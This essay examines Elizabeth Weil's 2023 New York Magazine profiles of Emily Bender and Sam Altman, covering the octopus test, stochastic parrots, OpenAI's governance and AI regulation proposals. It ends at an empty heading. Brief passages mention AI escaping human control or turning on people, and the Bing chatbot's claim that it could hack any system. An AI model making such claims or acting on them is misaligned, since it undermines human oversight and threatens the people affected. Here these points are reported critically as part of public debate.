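# New York Magazine's AI coverage in 2023: Elizabeth Weil's profiles of Emily Bender and Sam Altman

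## The magazine and the year of ChatGPT

New York Magazine is an American general-interest magazine published every two weeks. Clay Felker and Milton Glaser founded it in 1968 as a brasher rival to The New Yorker, and its editors later widened its coverage from the city to national politics, business, culture and technology. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the magazine ran two long profiles by the features writer Elizabeth Weil. Her subjects were on opposite sides of the public argument about artificial intelligence. In March she profiled Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of companies' claims about chatbots. In September she profiled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The magazine also ran a cover story by Josh Dzieza in June about the workers behind AI systems.

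The magazine's news and opinion site, Intelligencer, began in 2006 as Daily Intelligencer. The publisher later folded the magazine's technology section, Select All, into it, as MediaPost reported in *New York Magazine Combines Sections To Produce 'Intelligencer' Site*. Intelligencer's *About Us* lists politics, business, technology, sports and media as its subjects and promises coverage of "the powerful people who shape them". In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, the magazine hired John Herrman to write about technology for the site. The hiring announcement (New York Magazine, 2022) also describes the job of another recruit, features writer Simon van Zuylen-Wood, as covering major figures in politics, technology, business and culture.

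Weil came to that job from outside the technology press. She had been a writer-at-large for The New York Times Magazine and then covered California and climate at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, according to Wellesley Free Library's *Wellesley High School Writer*. The page *Elizabeth Weil* on the archive site Longform lists her profiles of a champion skier and a young runner, and a story about a San Francisco crime boss. She once told Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism, that she doesn't write about "super important" things. Her experience is in profiling people, and the technical claims in her two AI profiles rely heavily on her interviewees.

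### How a profile differs from a news report

A profile is a long article about one person, based on interviews with that person and with friends, colleagues and opponents, and it usually takes months. A news report is narrower in scope. When Altman got his job back after a brief dismissal in November 2023, a Fortune headline reported his return and the names of two new directors, all of which a reader could check. The print subtitle of Weil's profile of him, *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), ends with the question "Do we know enough about him?", which no single fact could settle.

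Profile writers argue largely through the scenes they choose. The online version of Weil's profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), opens at a San Francisco conference on wisdom and technology, where a Buddhist monk assures the crowd that Altman "has a pure heart". Altman then suggests that the monk might write down ten pages of values for an AI to follow, and Weil notes that the audience "got quieter still". She leaves readers to conclude that the people in the room distrusted him. Weil chose to open with this moment out of many public appearances, and that choice is open to dispute even if every detail is accurate.

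The choice of sources matters as much. Molly Fischer, who wrote for New York Magazine before moving to The New Yorker, advises profile writers to keep interviewing until nobody suggests a new name, according to HIE Showcase's *Molly Fischer of the New Yorker shares her notes on magazine writing*. Most of what a writer gathers that way never reaches print. Even without offering an opinion, the writer steers readers by deciding who gets three paragraphs, who gets one sentence and who speaks last.

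Magazine writers often give their own opinions. The author Michael Pollan told the podcast Longform that editors give writers a good deal of slack to say what they think at the end of a 10,000-word piece. Weil writes as "I" and "we" in both profiles, and she ends the one about Bender with her own warning about a society that can't tell people from machines. A single page can therefore mix an interviewee's claims with Weil's observations and opinions, and each needs a different kind of checking.

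### Large language models and artificial general intelligence

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers collect the text, much of it from the internet, and split it into short pieces, usually words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might follow. After "She poured the tea into the", a well-trained model gives "cup" a high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. During training, software compares each prediction with the piece that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that piece slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

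That procedure produces a program that can continue text but isn't yet a helpful chatbot. Companies then train the model further on examples that people write or rate. Paid data annotators do this work, and they also label the images, video and other material that other kinds of AI learn from. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) is about these annotators.

Weil's (2023) profile of Bender, *You Are Not a Parrot*, gives a shorter, standard account of LLMs, in which they find patterns in huge troves of text and use them to guess the next word. She also calls the models "great at mimicry and bad at facts", a judgment about the systems of early 2023. People disagreed then about whether a program that learns by prediction can also understand what it writes, and the definition of an LLM doesn't settle the question.

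The technology was also less new than the excitement suggested. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, pointed out in WNYC Studios' *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* that the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, belonged to a line that had existed for several years. OpenAI had added a simple chat window that anyone could use.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hoped-for or feared AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The definition is loose, so how near AGI seems depends on the standard a speaker uses. Altman has described it as the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", a phrase that Weil cites as an example of his tone-deafness. Yet she describes his company's founding mission as building a computer that can "think like a human in every way". A machine could do a co-worker's job and still fall well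 short of that. ChatGPT's release led many people to see LLMs as a path to AGI, while others thought that the comparison gave a text predictor too much credit.

### Critics, builders and people who study extinction

The public argument of 2023 had at least three parties, and news coverage often ran them together.

Ethics critics are researchers and writers who stress the harm that AI does now. They write about biased systems, badly paid annotators, companies that train on other people's work without asking, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They distrust talk of AGI, and many think it draws attention away from those problems. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, are both ethics critics. Weil interviewed Whittaker for the Altman profile.

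AGI builders are the companies and leaders trying to create AGI. OpenAI and Altman are the magazine's main example, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same aim. Builders sometimes warn about AGI as well as promote it. Weil reports that Altman told an investors' event in early 2023 that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us".

Extinction-risk researchers study how advanced AI might escape human control or kill very many people, and how to prevent it. Some work for the companies building advanced AI because they think people inside those companies need to work on the safety of the most powerful models, while others want the companies to stop building it.

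Altman's warnings resemble those of the extinction-risk researchers, but his business is making and selling the systems he warns about. The builders' opponents also differ among themselves. An ethics critic who objects to a hiring program that discriminates against Black applicants wants companies to fix or withdraw a product already in use. An extinction-risk researcher worries mostly about future systems, and may take the builders' hopes of reaching AGI more seriously than an ethics critic would. Both might favour regulation but disagree about what the law should cover.

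These labels leave people out. Christopher Manning, who argues with Bender in her profile, is a Stanford computer scientist and linguist with a stake in an AI venture fund, and he fits none of them well. Writers at the magazine also used other labels. In his column *Screen Time*, Herrman (2024) described the people who argue about AI online as "fans, critics, doomers, accelerationists, grifters, and rare insiders". "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, whether or not they do any research. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster.

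### From November 2022 to November 2023

In mid-November 2022, Meta released Galactica, an LLM for scientific writing, and took it down after three days. In her New York Magazine profile of Altman, Weil writes that Meta removed the bot because it couldn't tell truth from falsehood; in her profile of Bender, she mentions its "racist rants" instead. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also made things up, but Altman kept it online and argued that the world needed to get used to such systems.

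ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and a hundred million a month within two months, according to *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023), a New Yorker review of the year. Google responded with a chatbot named Bard, and Meta with a model named LLaMA. Herrman's first long look at ChatGPT for Intelligencer, "The Machine Will Speak With You Now", appeared in December 2022.

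In February 2023 Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and some users' conversations with the chatbot turned strange. Roose published a long exchange in which it told him that it could hack into any system on the internet. Weil's profile of Bender went online soon afterwards, on 1 March. Weil opened by listing Bing, Galactica and ChatGPT as things Bender had seen coming.

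OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, on 14 March, two weeks after the Bender profile, so everything in the profile about what LLMs can do concerns earlier systems. The two public statements that made extinction a mainstream subject also came after the profile. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first, an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the big laboratories carried on. That spring Bender was a guest on Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry, and the show notes for the episode, *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*, listed the letter alongside her papers and her New York Magazine profile.

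On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, who had not signed the March letter, signed this statement, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many extinction-risk researchers. The statement did not commit AI developers who signed it to stop any of their work.

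Altman was then partway through a tour of 25 cities in 22 countries. New York Magazine printed pictures of him meeting the prime minister of Spain on 22 May, the president of France on 23 May, the British prime minister on 24 May, and the leaders of India and South Korea in June.

Dzieza's feature on annotators appeared on 20 June as a joint project with The Verge, a technology site that then belonged, like New York Magazine, to Vox Media. Meyer (2023) covered it in Fortune the next day, in *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*. James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, completed its purchase of the magazine, without The Verge, in July 2026. *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Marketplace's radio interview with Dzieza, identifies the feature as that week's cover story, which ran in the same summer that heads of government were receiving Altman.

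Weil met Altman at OpenAI's office in late August, and her profile of him came out on 25 September, when his hold on the company looked secure. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November. One replacement, Emmett Shear, lasted 72 hours, and by 22 November Fortune was reporting Altman's return under a new board.

The articles are easy to confuse in later references because two of the three features have different titles in print and online. Pixel Envy's *Inside the A.I. Factory*, a blog post about Dzieza's story, uses the online title, while the print title is "AI Is a Lot of Work". The online title of the Altman profile adds his name and a verb to the print title, which makes it a claim about him. The Bender profile has the same title in both, though the print edition is dated earlier than the online version.

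| Feature | Online title and date | Print title and issue |
|---|---|---|
| Weil on Bender | "You Are Not a Parrot", 1 March 2023 | "You Are Not a Parrot", 27 February – 12 March 2023 |
| Dzieza on data annotators | "Inside the A.I. Factory", 20 June 2023 | "AI Is a Lot of Work", 19 June – 2 July 2023 |
| Weil on Altman | "Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age", 25 September 2023 | "The Oppenheimer of Our Age", 25 September – 8 October 2023 |

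## "You Are Not a Parrot": the profile of Emily Bender

Weil begins her profile of Bender with an imaginary octopus. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, invented it for *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on whether language models understand anything (NLU stands for natural-language understanding). The argument had started on Twitter in 2018, and the paper won a prize at a leading computational-linguistics conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate.

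### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

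The octopus handles small talk well. One day A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

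Weil leaves out the catapult exchange, which is a loss because it shows A supplying all the meaning in an empty reply. She also changes the ending. In her version A "feels duped" and discovers the octopus's deception, but in the original the bear eats A before that can happen.

The argument behind the story depends on two definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding "Open the window!" means getting from those words to the speaker's wish about a window. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a program that sees nothing else can't learn which intentions go with them, however much text it reads.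 For the same reason, they argue, a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen one run can't learn what they do.

The claim covers only systems that learn purely by predicting strings of text. Bender and Koller allow that photographs, feedback from conversations or labelled examples might supply some of what such systems lack. Weil applies the octopus analogy to ChatGPT without mentioning this exception, although OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers.

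The paper also includes a small experiment in which Bender and Koller told GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that a bear was chasing them and that they had only sticks. The model's output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five tries, and Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond "any pure LM".

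### Bender's career and the parrot paper

Weil then recounts that Bender earned a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2000, joined the University of Washington in 2003 and started its master's programme in computational linguistics in 2005. At a conference in 2019, Bender asked every speaker who hadn't named a language which one they were working on, though everyone knew it was English. Researchers now call the practice of naming the language the Bender Rule. From there, Weil asks whose words the models learn from and answers that people who write online are disproportionately white, male and rich.

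Weil wrongly states in that passage that ChatGPT's training data can't include e-books from a university library because copyright protects them. Copyright can make copying illegal, but it doesn't stop a company from doing it, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections of books among the training data.

Bender's best-known animal metaphor, the stochastic parrot, came a year after the octopus, in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which she wrote with three co-authors. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot joins word forms according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Bender explained in Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics* that she and her co-authors added the parrot emoji at the end of the title for fun.

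Most of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, and it collects existing criticisms rather than reporting new experiments. Weil lists biased output, training data too large for anyone to inspect, harm to the climate, and systems that lock in the language of the past. In a lecture summarised in Northeastern University's *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender also stressed the neglect of languages with little digital text. None of these complaints depends on whether a model understands what it writes, since one that did could still be biased and use a great deal of electricity.

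Two of the authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team. Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused, and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru lost her job in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, and both told the press that Google was retaliating. Weil doesn't give Google's account, which was that it had accepted Gebru's resignation and that Mitchell had broken its conduct and security rules. Weil also writes that the two women lost their jobs after the paper came out, but by her own dates it came out in March 2021, after both had gone, and their dispute with Google was over a draft.

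The fight made the phrase famous, and people in the industry adopted it as a joke. On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The tweet can be read as dismissive or as a serious suggestion that human speech is prediction too. Bender took it seriously. She told Weil that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their estimate of themselves to match. That may be true of some of them, but a claim about their motives doesn't settle how much of human speech is prediction.

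### The dispute with Christopher Manning

For the opposing view, Weil turns to Christopher Manning, whom she calls Bender's "current nemesis". The two shared a panel at a computational-linguistics conference in July 2022. Bender said that children learn language through their relationships with caregivers, and Manning said that they learn largely as an LLM does, by setting themselves prediction problems. The octopus paper cites research that supports Bender. Babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after listening to a live speaker but not after watching television. That research shows how babies learn, though, and a machine might learn language differently.

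Weil points out that Manning has a financial interest in AI, through his stake in a venture fund, and that Bender has none. Readers should know this, but it doesn't bear on whether his theory of meaning is right, and Weil's account of that theory is thin. She writes that he "believes language doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself". Manning (2022) makes a milder claim in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, that meaning comes from a network of connections between a word and other things, which may be objects or other words.

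Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows part of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one knows more. A person who has only been told that it's like an oboe still knows something, as does a person who has only seen the word in a novel where musicians play shehnais outside a house before a celebration. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and language models have some of it. He adds that their grasp of words is often very incomplete and that they need other kinds of sensory data, which is close to what Bender and Koller say about photographs.

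When Weil asked Manning to define meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." She prints the reply but omits the definition in his paper. Bender and Koller make nearly the same admission in the octopus paper, where they write that defining meaning is "notoriously hard".

Two of Weil's background statements need correcting. The first is that Manning "proposed the term distributional semantics", the idea that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. Manning presents it as the ordinary approach of modern language processing and refers readers to an earlier introduction. In slides from a talk, Bender (2024) traces the link between similar contexts and similar meanings to the linguists Zellig Harris in 1954 and J. R. Firth in 1957. The octopus paper, published two years before Manning's article, has a section headed "Distributional semantics".

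The second is that until recently "philosophers and linguists alike agreed with Bender's take" that words need referents, things in the world they stand for. This is partly right, since Manning himself calls the reference view the dominant one in linguistics and philosophy. But the agreement wasn't unanimous, and people had been connecting meaning with use since at least Wittgenstein in the 1950s. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) draws on another old rival, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Bender's view also isn't simply about reference, since her definition depends on what a speaker intends.

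Much of the quarrel is about how to define meaning. If meaning requires a link to a speaker's intentions, and the training text holds no trace of them, a text-only model can't have it. But the model does have some meaning if a network of links between words is enough. Weil presents this second position as a willingness to bend the "basic tenets of linguistics" to suit the technology, which makes one side of an unsettled dispute sound like a mistake.

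### From meaning to human worth

Weil changes subject halfway through the profile, following Bender to Toronto for a lecture called "Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of AI". Bender argues that treating the brain as a computer and the computer as a brain gives people too little credit and machines too much. Her argument is substantive and links the two halves of the article, but Weil offers no evidence that people who make this comparison treat others worse.

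A man in the audience then asks why moral respect should depend on being human. He grants that perhaps all humans deserve it and doubts only that their species is the reason. Philosophers who write about animals have defended that position for decades, and Weil acknowledges that ecologists and animal advocates say similar things. But in her last paragraph, she uses his words as an example of what "we can't have".

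The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the most complete case in the piece. He says societies punish counterfeiters harshly because fake money destroys trust, and that "counterfeit people" are at least as dangerous, so the companies that make them should be legally liable. His argument doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. It is even in slight tension with the octopus test, because it gets stronger as the imitation improves, while the octopus is supposed to fail when something important is at stake. The two are consistent only if chatbots fool people in everyday conversation and fail them in emergencies.

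Then Weil has tea with Blake Lemoine, whom Google had fired in 2022 after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. He asks her to imagine a sex doll with a chatbot inside that says no. He argues that people who get used to ignoring the wishes of things that seem human may start to ignore the wishes of humans too. Weil makes a similar point in reply, and he agrees. Yet she ends the article with "grown men, sipping tea" who pose thought experiments about raping dolls. Readers remember how creepy this is and may miss that she and Lemoine share a worry.

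The theorist Judith Butler makes the charge of fascism, seeing "a fascist form of the human" in the dream of perfecting people through AI. Weil writes that some people want to become "a superspecies", but she doesn't quote anyone who says that some humans are worth less than others. She arrives at that idea by placing Altman's tweet, the man in Toronto, a friend who thinks a good enough machine might count as human, and Lemoine's doll one after another. These people disagree about much. Someone can also believe both that LLMs understand language and that all humans have equal worth, since the two beliefs are independent.

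The scene with Bender's students is quieter and more persuasive. One of them, Elizabeth Conrad, wants tools that people can use in ordinary language. She asks why anyone would build a program that pretends to be sad about a lost phone, which is a design question a company could act on.

### How readers responded

Bender liked the article. On 10 March 2023, annoyed by a New York Times op-ed by "the world's most famous linguist", she told her followers to "read this, not that" and thanked Weil for her reporting. The blog New Savanna reproduces the tweets. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, her colleague at the University of Washington, called the article the "must-read article for the day". In *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, the host of the language blog Languagehat wrote that Bender "says the things that need to be said", and that her remark about denying humanity to humans made him want to stand up and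 cheer. The weblog kottke.org shared the octopus thought experiment with general readers in *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs*.

The objections were mostly to the animal analogies. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, was disappointed and thought the arguments assumed what they set out to prove. He argued that if human thinking happens in a network of neurons, it is essentially a matter of probabilities too. Even if it is, brains could still have a connection to the world that a text predictor lacks. On New Savanna, Bill Benzon called "stochastic parrot" "rhetorically brilliant, but misleading". He thinks Manning is right about the relations between words, Bender is right about intention, and a theory of meaning needs both. He also noticed the mistake about "distributional semantics".

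A commenter at Languagehat, whom others there call TR, made the sharpest criticism of the octopus. Most people have never met an angry bear either, so their advice would come largely from things they had heard or read, and the octopus could have picked up the same things from the cable. Whether a language model has some internal picture of the world, TR went on, is something to find out by experiment. TR also thought that the article was unfair to Lemoine. TR hadn't read the original paper, and allowed that the magazine might have taken more care over Bender's earrings than over her arguments. (She wore dangling octopuses in Toronto.)

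### The octopus after 2023

The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has failed for the systems people use. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears by drawing on what people have written about them, much as TR expected. They also learned to do arithmetic, and then far harder mathematics. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of the hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. His title mocked the phrase "stochastic parrot", and he added a note for readers who scolded him for insulting the models. Three days later, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of a conjecture from the late 1970s,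 that a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula built from addition and multiplication.

These results also undercut the octopus paper's explanation for apparent understanding, that a generous listener fills in the sense. The Riemann proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean can't fill in missing sense the way A did on her island. Manning was too cautious here as well when he expected, in 2022, that models would keep lacking a human-level ability for careful logical reasoning.

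Robots test the link between words and things more directly. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but they could finish real tasks by directing a separate program trained to handle the movement. Either way, a model has to connect its instructions with the objects around the robot, which the octopus couldn't do.

None of this refutes Bender and Koller's claim about meaning as they stated it, because these systems have been trained to do more than predict text. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on the same kind of work, points out that people now use "LLM" for agents that handle more than language. Companies also train models on problems with checkable answers. Bender and Koller concede in the octopus paper that test cases included with Java code could give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding", and feedback from a proof checker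 looks similar. So their argument may still hold for a pure text predictor, but it is much less informative about the products Weil was warning readers about.

The paper partly admits a deeper difficulty. Bender and Koller write that if a program learned to translate well from unpaired texts in two languages, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that good translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who accepts the second explanation can also apply it to bears, sums and theorems, and then no performance could count against the claim. Bender has kept to the original point about evidence from text. Her slides for a later lecture add a 2023 thought experiment about the National Library of Thailand, in which a reader who knows no Thai has unlimited time with Thai books but no pictures or translations.

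Bender answered her critics in May 2026, and again in IEEE Spectrum in June. In May she said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, and allowed that models trained on both images and text may understand in a very thin sense. That concession fits what she and Koller wrote about photographs in 2020. Her defence of the phrase is harder to accept, because critics had disputed it as a description all along. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to it on those grounds. The 2021 definition also describes the parrot as stitching words together "haphazardly", a word that poorly describes a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

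## "The Oppenheimer of Our Age": the profile of Sam Altman

In her second AI profile, Weil asks how far the public should trust one man with this technology. The print subtitle describes Altman as insisting that his AI could destroy civilization "even as he hastens its advancement". Weil gives no explicit verdict, but nearly every scene leans towards distrust.

### The monk, the office and the tour

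The monk at the San Francisco conference was Jack Kornfield, a bestselling author who had known Altman for several years. He called Altman a "servant leader" and said they meditated together and discussed how to program compassion into a machine. A character reference like this shows at best that Altman means well, not who would stop him if he turned out to be wrong. Altman answered on stage that "we" should decide what AI may do and then enforce it, and Weil calls that pronoun "a tiny word with royal overtones".

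When Weil interviewed Altman at OpenAI's office in August, he told her about a listener who had come to the talk afraid that OpenAI would choose the values in its AI. Altman persuaded this person that the world would choose them, and the listener left more nervous. The story complicates Weil's case a little, since it suggests that some people fear democratic control of AI more than control by the company. Altman also said he sympathized with the view that something like OpenAI should be a government project. Weil attributes his gentler manner partly to media training, though she also says she found him likable.

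Weil describes Altman's world tour as "a kind of debutante party". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (Kahn, 2023), a report for Fortune, describes a rougher stop in London, where both protesters and people wanting selfies greeted him at a packed university auditorium. Weil leaves out the protesters, but she reports that in Munich, Altman asked the audience whether OpenAI should open-source GPT-5, which means publishing the model for anyone to run and alter. The crowd said yes, and he told them that OpenAI was "definitely not going to do that". Weil doesn't mention the safety argument for refusing, which is that people can strip the safeguards from a published model. Still, the exchange makes his talk of collective decisions less convincing.

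### From nonprofit to capped profit

Altman learned his trade at Y Combinator, an investment firm that gives new companies advice and money, usually $125,000 for a 7 percent stake. He became its president in 2014. Weil quotes a blog post from those years in which he wrote that the best founders want to create "something closer to a religion" and find that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. OpenAI followed roughly that path, starting in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission and adding a business later.

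Money was short from the beginning. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Musk thought OpenAI had no hope of competing with Google on this budget and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He left in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. It initially capped investors' returns at a hundred times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Weil reports that many people saw the cap as "an optics move". It would limit returns only if the company earned enormous sums, though its founders did envision earning that much.

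She leaves out that the nonprofit's board controlled the company and that four other people could fire Altman. This is the part of the structure that matters most to her question of how much readers had to trust one man. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and even cancel what the company owed its shareholders.

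Weil also writes that Altman founded OpenAI "from deep within" effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. An email he sent Musk in May 2015 doesn't support this. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also proposes that a nonprofit hold the technology and that the people building it get startup-style pay. His argument is about who should develop AI first, and people with no interest in effective altruism make it too.

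Later accounts put Altman at the edge of the movement. Fortune (2024) wrote that he "paid lip service" to its principles. Karen Hao has covered OpenAI for years. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, she finds the real adherents among the company's safety staff and reports that many people were unsure where Altman stood. Weil seems to have attributed to him the beliefs of people he worked with.

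### The Oppenheimer comparison

Altman invited the comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In a 2015 email to Musk, he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". He told reporters that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday, and he paraphrased Oppenheimer to The New York Times: "Technology happens because it's possible." After seeing Christopher Nolan's film in the summer of 2023, he complained on Twitter that it wouldn't inspire children to become physicists. Weil finds this baffling in someone who knew how much Oppenheimer came to regret. The New Yorker writer Andrew Marantz later used the comparison too, explaining in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman makes it "constantly".

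The comparison with Oppenheimer is partly accurate. Both men led the making of something they believed could kill enormous numbers of people, and both had a rival in mind, Nazi Germany for Oppenheimer and Google for Altman. Both then called for international control. Altman has asked for inspectors, but Oppenheimer went further. He was the main scientific voice behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which concluded that inspection alone would fail and proposed an international body that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself.

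The comparison fails because Altman's job differs from Oppenheimer's. Altman doesn't do the science. He raises money, hires people and deals with governments, which is closer to the work of General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer worked for a government at war, which decided when to use the bomb, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to release a product and then sells it.

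The bigger problem with the headline is that it accepts Altman's side of an unsettled argument. Nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after August 1945, but in 2023 researchers were still arguing about whether language models would lead to anything so dangerous. The comparison even flatters Altman, because it makes his product as momentous as he says it is. Weil had devoted much of her spring profile to Bender's case that chatbots only mimic understanding, yet she never considers how that case would affect the comparison in her own headline.

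### An atomic agency for AI

Altman's main policy idea came from the same history. On 22 May 2023, early in his tour, he and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than AGI, and wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't secretly making weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect its systems, demand audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find such projects. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules first, and individual countries could follow.

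The proposal has many exemptions. Companies could keep building models below the threshold without licences or audits, and national governments would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. The three wrote that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". OpenAI was asking for light rules on the products it was selling, with strict rules only for systems that nobody had built.

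Jathan Sadowski, a technology writer and podcaster, told Weil that this was a cynical move. Altman could ask for a complex new agency "knowing damn well that that agency will never get created", and if governments did create one, he would already have shaped it. More than three years later, no such agency exists, as Sadowski predicted. That doesn't show what Altman expected, since people often propose treaties sincerely and fail. OpenAI's response to laws that were actually on the way is better evidence. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European Union officials not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the coming AI Act. Weil didn't use that report, though she could have. Critics were still suspicious in April 2026, when Fortune reported that they were calling a newer set of OpenAI policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

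Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who evaluates safety procedures for drones and nuclear plants, made a more technical objection. In her field, reducing a risk starts with stating precisely what the machine can do and how it could cause harm, but Altman talks about annihilation in general. Someone might use AI to design a virus or launch nuclear missiles, or an AI might itself turn on people, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. OpenAI's threshold partly avoids this problem, because an inspector can measure computing power without knowing which danger to expect. But the inspector would still need to know what to look for once inside, which the proposal doesn't specify.

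Khlaaf also thinks no new agency is necessary. She wants governments to regulate AI where people use it, so that aviation rules cover AI in aircraft and copyright law covers AI trained on copyrighted books. The regulators for this already exist and know their industries. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which a company can release to millions of people before any one industry's regulator has reason to examine it. Governments can regulate both uses and models. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for particular uses such as hiring and adds duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by computing power.

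Khlaaf's last point is about priorities. "If you can't even keep your system from discriminating against Black people," she asked, how will you stop it from destroying humanity? The technical argument is loose, because a company could fix its biased outputs and still lose control of a much stronger system. But her criticism of the companies' character is harder to answer. She says the leading companies have the money and knowledge to reduce these harms, so failing to do it "is a choice". In its proposal, OpenAI warned against applying the standards meant for superintelligence to weaker systems, arguing that this would water down the focus. Khlaaf thinks a company earns trust on the large danger by dealing with the small ones first.

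### Whose creative work?

Meredith Whittaker's complaint is about what AI companies are already doing. She told Weil that they are "laying claim to the creative output of millions, billions of people" and using it to build systems that undermine those people's livelihoods. By then the novelist Michael Chabon and other authors had sued OpenAI over the use of their books.

Weil sets this beside a tweet in which Altman wrote that everything creative is a remix of the past "plus epsilon", multiplied by the quality of the feedback and the number of attempts. Mathematicians usually use epsilon for a very small amount. She asked Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematics professor at Bentley University, to write the tweet as a formula, and he couldn't tell whether Altman meant C = R + εQN or C = (R + ε)QN. C is the creative work, R the remix, Q the quality of the feedback and N the number of attempts. Feedback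 and repetition multiply only the new part, ε, in the first version but everything in the second.

Weil concludes from this that Altman was "arguing that creativity doesn't really exist". Both formulas contain ε, so he was saying that the original part is small. That belief is still convenient for him, because novelists are suing his company.

### Altman's case for building it

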